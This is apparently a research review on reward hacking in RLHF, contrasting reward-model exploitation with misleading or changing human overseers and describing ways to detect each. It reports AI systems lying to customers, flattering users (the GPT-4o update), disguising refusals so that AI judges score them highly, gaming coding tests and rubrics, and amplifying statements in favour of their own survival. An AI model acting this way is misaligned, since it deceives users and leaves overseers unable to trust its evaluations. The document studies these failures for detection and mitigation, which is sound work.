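About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether a message would get one. To check the model, they had ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions it had produced in live tests.

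The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
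| Predicted score, change from baseline | – | +18% | +33% |
| Real Love reactions, change from baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

A 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

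The trained versions also said goodbye too often. The aggressive version overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

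Han and colleagues call the farewells reward hacking. But real reactions rose, which would not have happened if the policy had only exploited the predictor. The predicted gains were larger than the real ones, but both predictions fall within the uncertainty ranges of the live results, roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The predictor may therefore have had no extra error on the trained chatbots.

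The farewells can explain little of the rise. Even if every additional "bye" had still had twice the usual chance of getting a heart, the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The tone therefore passes the fresh look, because users gave more hearts when they saw it. The needless farewells probably fail, because a heart after "bye" may have been a response to the whole conversation, and a user cut off in the middle of one has little reason to give it. We would need the reaction rate for farewells that came too early to settle this, and the published results do not include it.

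The full-information question has no clear answer here. Someone who taps a heart to end a friendly chat has not judged the message accurate or useful, so there may be no mistake for more information to correct. Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and they expected it to be useful only for tone and style. The fall in the helpfulness score suggests that responses did become less helpful, but that score comes from another learned model, trained on different people's judgements.

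So a policy can gain from the gap between a signal and what developers want without misleading or changing anyone. In terms of the three scores, this gap is part of the human error, because the human score here is a rate of hearts. But giving people a tone they like shouldn't be called "manipulation" when developers chose to count hearts.

### Misleading people the policy never met

A policy trained against a frozen reward model has no contact with people during training, so it cannot raise its reward by influencing them. It can still mislead people after deployment, as Wen and colleagues' programming policy did.

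Misleading the overseer therefore requires an error that people and their learned model share, but not an influence path. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes people harder to exploit than the reward model, because training directly rewards the policy for fooling the model, while a trick that fools the model works on people only if it generalises to them.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows one way such an error can be shared. The researchers trained a shopping chatbot on feedback from a language model that played the customer. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. When the simulated customers rated the service right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who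 wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

A real shopper without the table would also be unable to catch that lie, so it could easily work on people as well as simulated customers. A trick that relied on a quirk of the simulating model probably wouldn't work on people. In an online study, participants made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used a chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, which suggests that the problem was not confined to the simulation.

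One policy will usually learn both to exploit the learned model and to mislead people. Suppose training raises the model's predicted approval by 30 points, real raters' approval by 20, and the approval fully informed raters would give by 5. Then 10 points of the gain come from exploiting the model, 15 from misleading people, and 5 from real improvement. In the 2026 review of Wen and colleagues' code, Chandna and colleagues treat a higher reward-model score without higher accuracy as an important precondition for misleading people. If the model's reward rises only with real quality, the policy learns no trick that could transfer to human raters.

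A system can also learn slower kinds of influence from a frozen model, but only if the model represents how people change, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed did. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't reward a strategy that takes weeks.

### Alignment tampering

Policies also affect their reward through the data that developers collect. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers that the policy wrote. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, ICML 2026) shows how these comparisons can strengthen a bias that no rater likes.

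Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not the word belonged, or poor answers that did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked sets of four answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst of each set as a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. In a survey with human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

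The raters chose answers for their quality, but their comparisons didn't record the reasons for their choices, and the resulting reward model learned to reward the word "AI" itself. Given pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, whereas GPT-4.1 chose the version without it in 79.4%. Training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling also amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

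The matched pairs fail the fresh look because GPT-4.1, which stood in for the raters, disagreed with the reward model about the same text. The policy is therefore exploiting the reward model. Nobody's beliefs or preferences changed, and nobody had to misunderstand an answer. The policy's outputs affect the preference data, which shapes the reward model, which in turn shapes the policy. This causal route bypasses the person's state, so it is not an influence path, even though "tampering" sounds like something done to the overseer.

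A further experiment fits neither failure. Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four others that were trained without the skewed data and scored answers without "AI" higher when content was similar. The bias still grew under best-of-16 sampling. The better answers mostly contained the word, so correctly selecting for quality also selected for the word. A fully informed rater would prefer a good answer without "AI", but the policy rarely produces one, so they would make the same choice. When the team made both kinds of answer equally good, the bias stopped growing.

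The fresh-look and full-information questions therefore need a stated set of alternatives. A rater who can choose only between the policy's own answers can choose correctly every time and still reinforce something they would like to remove.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the model, and say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such a link. The link doesn't need to be deliberate or perfect. A weaker link also increased the bias, as did a version of the model without the "can you" trigger.

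### An AI judge in the person's place

Many developers now have a language model judge outputs directly. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a wider move away from having people judge individual answers, because people can't keep up with the volume and difficulty of model outputs. They warn that policies and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

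When an AI judge stands in for a person, a policy that gains from the judge's disagreements with that person is exploiting a learned model, even if its confident claims or praise for the reader look like persuasion. AI judges also make errors that people don't always share. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model evaluators chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias. That equation has no separate term for a person's rating, so it can't show whether a person would share the judge's mistake.

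In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used a language model in place of the overseer. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used those to train policies. When the small judges gave scores without first reasoning, the policies' rewards from them rose while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell, which is the usual pattern of model exploitation.

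Small judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. But one of these policies had learned to refuse requests and present its refusals in a way that convinced AI judges, including GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. The policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

If gpt-oss-120b is the overseer, this policy misled it after training only on a copy, as with the frozen reward model. If the overseer is the person who asked for a story, the policy exploited a chain of learned models, because that person would see at once that there was no story. The study included no human raters, but the second description matters more for users. It also shows that a stronger AI judge can't always replace a fresh check by a person.

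A rubric, or written list of grading criteria, adds another possible source of error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a rubric for that question. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. These models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

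With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy earned more and more undeserved credit. Early in training on the medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. A common mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. With a better training judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

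Using the better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Strong models that applied the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong models asked for an overall judgement preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The answer to the fresh-look question therefore depends on the instructions, since someone told to apply the rubric would confirm the high score but someone asked which answer is better would not. The policy exploited an omission in the rubric, and neither result means that anyone was deceived.

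### What survives of the distinction

The distinction between predicting a person's judgement wrongly and predicting a mistaken judgement correctly applies in all these cases. It doesn't depend on what the policy intended or on whether it interacted with anyone during training. But a fresh rating is well defined only once developers specify who gives it, what instructions the rater follows and which alternatives the rater compares.

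Some failures fit neither category. Developers can count hearts when they want something else, or leave accuracy out of a rubric. A policy can put a bias in every good answer it offers. In such cases, the learned model may predict people's judgments perfectly, and people may understand exactly what they are approving, so neither a more accurate model nor better-informed raters would be enough. Developers would have to change what they measure or widen the choice of answers.

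Raters can be more or less fully informed, and ten more minutes, a set of test results or a report on how a purchase turned out might each change the rating again. More information may never settle a matter of taste, or show which of a person's values should count after the policy has changed them. The size of each error also varies between outputs, so it makes more sense to divide a policy's gain in reward among the categories than to put the whole policy in one.

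## How each failure can be detected

Developers have to compare how different judges score the same outputs to detect either failure. Four measurements are enough to tell the failures apart: the model score, a fresh rating from people who use the system, a fresh rating from comparable people who have never used it, and the true score. The usual substitute for the true score is a rating from people who have never used the system but have enough time and information to judge its output.

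The table shows how each score changes if training has only one effect.

| Effect of training | Model score | Fresh rating, users | Fresh rating, people never exposed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Model exploitation | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| Misleading the overseer | Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
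| Changing the overseer | Rises once the model learns from newer feedback | Rises | Flat | Flat by the person's earlier standards |

Model exploitation creates a gap between the model score and fresh ratings. Misleading users creates a gap between fresh ratings and the true score, and it affects newcomers as much as regular users, since both will believe a false report that a booking succeeded. If the policy has changed its users, they give higher ratings than comparable people who were never exposed to it.

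In an earlier example, training raised the model's predicted approval by 30 points, real raters' approval by 20 and fully informed approval by 5. Suppose the real raters were regular users, and approval among unexposed people rose by 12 points. Then 10 points of the 30-point gain come from exploiting the model, 8 from changing users, 7 from misleading people and 5 from real improvement.

### What the measurements cost

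Training already computes the model score, so getting it takes almost no extra work. But outside researchers often can't run a company's reward model, and a policy trained directly on users' reactions has no model score.

Fresh ratings cost money, and detecting small changes takes many of them. If about half of all outputs win approval, developers need roughly 400 ratings of each version of the policy for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the approval rate. For a two-point change, they need nearly 10,000 per version. A recommender platform also can't collect fresh reactions to a new feed without showing it to real viewers.

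The effort needed to find the true score varies widely between tasks. Testing whether a program is correct may take seconds, but judging medical advice may require an expert, and the value of a purchase may become clear only after months of use. For matters of taste, there may be no true score.

To get ratings from unexposed people, the developer needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random before the system could influence anyone. The developer must then keep the groups apart long enough for people to change. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* explains that long experiments tie up user traffic and delay product changes, so most experiments last only days or weeks. Once nearly everyone uses a system, comparable unexposed people may no longer exist. Taking people off the system doesn't make them equivalent to people who never used it, as the lasting effects of X's algorithm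 suggest.

### Looking inside the reward model

An automatic warning during training would detect model exploitation with less effort. The reward model's score can't provide this warning, because answers that exploit the model score as well as good ones. But the model computes each score from thousands of internal numbers, and these can differ between two answers with the same score.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, the Auditor, on these internal numbers. Its training examples included good answers and answers from a second model they had trained to exploit the reward model. They then compared three detectors on 500 good and 500 exploiting answers, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85.

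| Detector | Average for good answers | Average for exploiting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the answer | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the task and the kind of mistake. The reliability of its flags also depends on how common exploits are. With an error rate of 7% in both directions, about 41% of flagged answers would be exploits if exploits made up 5% of all answers, and about 90% if they made up 40%. In ordinary RLHF runs on three tasks, Beigi and colleagues found that between 26% and 42% of the policy's outputs eventually moved into the suspicious region, so the Auditor's flags would be most reliable late in training.

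The timing also differed between tasks. When the exploit was sycophancy, reward and real performance rose together for a long time before they separated. When it was excessive length, real performance peaked early and then declined. When the policy learned to game coding tests, real performance quickly fell below that of the starting model. A single early check could therefore miss a later failure.

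An Auditor trained to detect one kind of exploit may miss another. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length exploits scored 0.75 to 0.77 when tested on the other. Auditors trained on coding exploits and tested on either of these, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Exploitation can spread between areas even when detection transfers poorly. A policy trained only to game coding tests was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, so finding exploitation in one area is a reason to check others.

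The Auditor is much less likely to detect overseer manipulation, because it flags high scores that don't fit the pattern of what raters preferred, and a trick that fooled raters is part of that pattern. Beigi and colleagues reduced this problem by checking their good examples against known right answers, which developers can do only where such answers exist. They acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies. Their sycophancy task may already include some of these flaws, since raters often like agreement, and no people rated the answers in the study. Inspecting the policy's internals is not an easy alternative, since the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed.

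### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Developers who collect fresh human ratings can also miss model exploitation if they look only at averages. In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer used eight camera images from each attempt to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded. The researchers trained the robot's policy on this estimate and checked the results against the simulator's record of which drawer had opened.

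| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A person watching would see that the robot had opened the wrong drawer, so this is model exploitation. Yet Robometer passed the two checks that developers normally rely on, because it distinguished successes from failures and the success rate rose during training. Comparing the model score with real success also barely showed the problem, since Robometer's average estimate of success rose by 13.7 points and real success rose by 10.2, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements.

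Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. This figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure:

0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer scored 54% on those, little better than guessing. It did far better on the other failures, in which the robot typically made little progress, and these largely determined the average.

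The exact solution to the training objective explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both, and the slightly higher score for successes didn't stop wrong-drawer attempts from increasing.

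Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a test that developers can run before training. They label the starting policy's attempts by outcome, score them with the reward model, and compare the average scores for each outcome. This took between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts for a single training run. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the result in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. When they rescored each simulated attempt on images with the other drawers put back in place, the rule predicted that wrong-drawer attempts would not increase, and they did not increase during training.

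The problem also appeared on a physical robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

The test works only for failures that someone has thought to label. The researchers knew to count wrong drawers, but a developer who asked raters only whether each attempt had succeeded would have received accurate answers and still missed the increase.

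### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's checks had a different gap when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through those checks.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

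| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users | These users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

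OpenAI chose the numbers over the experts' impressions and began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began the roughly 24-hour process of restoring the previous version.

Model exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because real users approved of the updated model. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal also rewarded. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well on both. Catching this error required judges who knew more or used different standards. The expert testers came closest, but their concerns were about tone and style and were hard to quantify.

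The episode doesn't show how far the model misled or changed anyone. Some people may have believed the praise, while others may have recognised it as flattery and enjoyed it anyway. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. To measure how those interactions evolved, the company would have had to follow users of both versions for longer.

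OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even if the evidence was subjective and the A/B results were good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, because it was sycophantic towards users in general. Such a test might not catch a chatbot that treats only a few people badly, like the ones in Williams and colleagues' experiments that passed standard benchmarks.

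### Measuring how users have changed

When someone watches more after several months on a feed, either the viewer has changed or the algorithm has learned more about what the viewer already liked. Either effect could last after an experiment ends.

Google developed a way to isolate how its search ads change users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes an ordinary A/B test followed by a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months. It will click on more ads then because there are more of them. Afterwards, both groups see the usual number. If the first group now clicks 3% less often than the other, the extra ads must have changed its behaviour.

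The post-period therefore estimates the gain from changing the overseer, as defined earlier, with clicks in place of ratings.

A post-period gives no results until the experiment is over. To get a running estimate, Google also showed the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one. These one-day users saw the same version that day as the long-term group but had different histories. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level and settled there.

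*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that this willingness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Poor ads taught people to ignore ads in general. Google therefore cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. A short A/B test could have favoured more ads, because it would have counted the extra clicks before people learned to ignore ads.

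The method tracked browsers through cookies, which people can delete, so it might have measured some peculiarity of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ad quality predicted the changes and there is no obvious reason for it to predict a bias in cookies. Their studies usually lasted about three months, so they had few data points even at Google.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

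A post-period works only if both groups see the same thing. In a personalised feed they don't, because the algorithm chooses videos based on each person's history, and the experiment has given the groups different histories. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of setting, where effects can change over time as users learn.

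*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

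In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The treatment group then used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. In the eighth week after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers think that the campaign mainly changed the algorithm, although both groups had the same ranking rule again in the post-period, which could suggest that the users had changed. The platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The reminders revealed this interest, and the platform then used it to choose better videos.

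To separate the two explanations, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user played

Suppose a viewer used to be recommended 100 gaming videos a week and watch 20, and is now recommended 120 and watches 30. Recommendations have risen by a factor of 1.2, and the share watched has risen from 20% to 25%, a factor of 1.25. The algorithm sets the number of recommendations and the viewer decides how many to watch, but each may be responding to a change in the other. The algorithm may recommend more gaming videos because the viewer has changed, and the viewer may watch a larger share because the algorithm selects better ones.

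Both factors changed in the experiment. Recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign, as we would expect if the algorithm had learned something about people's interest in celebrities. People played a larger share of recommended videos in almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. This suggests that people had not simply become more attached to the app, but Luo and colleagues can't fully rule it out.

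Some of the evidence fits their explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in people's recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. If the campaign had got some people into the habit of staying up later, and people watch more gaming videos at night, the mix would shift in a similar way, and the viewers would have changed too.

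A cleaner test would show both groups the same videos, chosen without using anyone's history. Any difference in their reactions would come from changes in the people. To measure the algorithm's part, engineers could run the old and new versions of the ranking model on the same stored viewing histories and compare what each recommends.

### When the comparison group is also affected

The sleep campaign could have changed the control group's recommendations too, because platforms train their models on data from all users. The measured effect would then be too small.

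Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the related problem of testing a new algorithm on only a small share of users. The old algorithm still determines what most people watch, which videos become popular, what creators make and much of the data that both algorithms learn from. The bias is

effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

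At Roblox, the gaming platform where Zheng and Zhao work, tests of a new thumbnail format showed no clear benefit, but engagement improved after launch. Creators may have adapted their thumbnails to the new format once many people could see it. Changes to ranking also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for either case, and other things may have changed between test and launch, so these examples illustrate the bias but don't show how large it usually is.

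The same bias could hide harmful influence. A feed that makes people angrier might have little effect when tested on 1% of users, while their friends stay calm and creators keep making the same videos. After a full launch, friends and creators could reinforce the change. A small test would miss this, no matter how well the platform measured the people in it.

One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, but this is expensive. Another is to increase the new version's share in stages, up to half of all users, and see whether its measured effect grows. If the feed is harmful, this would expose many more people to the harm to detect it.

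### Is model exploitation easier to detect?

Model exploitation usually seems the easiest failure to detect. The developer can store an output and have new raters judge it later, and these raters need no more time or expertise than the people who supplied the original training data. The developer needs a better judge than the overseer to detect that a policy has misled the overseer, and a comparison group planned in advance to detect that a policy has changed people.

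This advantage disappears when exploitation is rare. In the heavy-tailed reward example, a policy raised its average score by producing one extreme output in every 100,000. Raters would need to see about 300,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of finding one. Reviewing only the highest-scoring outputs would find one much sooner. But this works only if the exploits' scores stand out, and the scores of the robot's wrong drawers did not. If a capable agent planned a single irreversible action to exploit its reward model, a fresh rating would come too late.

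Developers also lose the advantage when they replace human raters with AI judges, because the judges can make the same mistakes as the reward model. This happened with the policy that disguised its refusals.

When the truth is easy to check, misleading the overseer can be the easier of the two failures to detect. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, automatic tests exposed the faulty programs, but finding out whether people would approve of them required paid evaluators. A developer could catch the chatbot that lied about bookings by comparing its replies with the booking tool's error messages, without asking any user.

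## How each failure grows, and which is worse

Model exploitation grows with optimisation pressure in a regular way, and researchers have fitted formulas to it. Nobody has established a comparable formula for overseer manipulation, which would take many versions of a policy, each trained harder than the last, and enough real people to rate them all. The nearest evidence comes from large experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's political opinions.

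### The rise and fall of the gold score

Even for model exploitation, human ratings cost too much to trace a whole curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons and optimised policies against them. The gold model could score any number of the policies' answers at little cost.

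The team applied pressure either by RL or by best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers, n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model. The results followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

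Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the penalty β in the training objective. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

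d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so log d = α/β − 1 at the peak. This means that

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

The table works through some invented values of β, with α equal to 1 throughout.

| Method | β | KL at the peak | Gain in gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 16 |
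| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| RL | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| RL | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

In the first row, a developer using best-of-n should stop at about 147 answers. Cutting β by a fifth raises the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak by about half, but nearly triples it at the RL peak, because the formula for the RL peak has β in an exponent. A slightly better reward model can therefore support much more RL, but a developer who slightly underestimates β will train far past the peak.

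RL also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL of 10 doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. Adding a KL penalty to RL had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

These formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that the small reward model scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which got 0.90 from the small reward model and −0.34 from the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

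Gao and colleagues link the two constants to causes of exploitation described earlier. The optimiser's curse wastes part of every gain but never reverses it, so the gold score climbs more slowly than the model score, and α reflects this effect. Errors far from the training data can turn gains into losses, and probably account for most of β. The earlier example of raters who like some warmth but not too much follows the best-of-n formula exactly, with α = √2 and β = ½, and peaks at a KL divergence of 2.

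### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while α for RL hardly changed. A developer could therefore estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on small ones.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones gave much better results. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

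Policy size mattered least. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between model score and gold score, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model.

That comparison covered two sizes of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that exploitation does escalate with capability. Weaker policies exaggerate surface features such as length, while more capable ones fabricate reasoning, exploit a particular judge's biases or tamper with tests and logs. The survey classifies published cases and doesn't measure how fast exploitation grows, but it includes behaviour that the policies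 of 2022 were not capable of.

The experiment also leaves out human error. The gold model stands in for the overseer and its ratings serve as the true score, so answers that fooled it would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the robot hand's camera trick as an example of what their set-up would miss. Their formulas therefore describe only model exploitation. They might not carry over exactly to human raters, because two reward models may have more errors in common with each other than with people.

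### How much optimisation the data can support

A formula for the effect of data arrived four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a policy that has a KL budget of K and a set of M comparisons. In their simplified theory, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

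σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the policy has too little freedom to use the information in the comparisons. When K is large, the comparisons don't contain enough information for more optimisation to help. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be roughly log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, this is about 8, which best-of-n sampling reaches at around 8,000 answers.

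If the gain grows with √log M, adding data increases it slowly. A developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, to raise the gain by about 40%.

The team tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. The theory gives a limit on what the best possible use of the comparisons could achieve. It doesn't predict how far the gold score will fall when a real reward model goes wrong, and nobody has yet tested it with human preferences.

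### Will policies outgrow the people who judge them?

A developer who trains a stronger policy can also train a larger reward model, but can't improve the human raters in the same way. Next year's raters will read about as fast and know about as much as this year's, while the policy may have become better at convincing them. If so, human error will account for a growing share of the reward gained in training, even if developers keep the reward model's error under control.

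The rise in Love reactions in Meta's trial fits this picture only loosely. Three versions of a chatbot are too few to show how the effect grows, and a Love reaction isn't evidence that anyone was misled.

The persuasion experiments test one premise of the argument, that policies are becoming more convincing. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o and another model counted the factual claims and checked their accuracy, and professional fact-checkers validated samples of their work.

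| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.6 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
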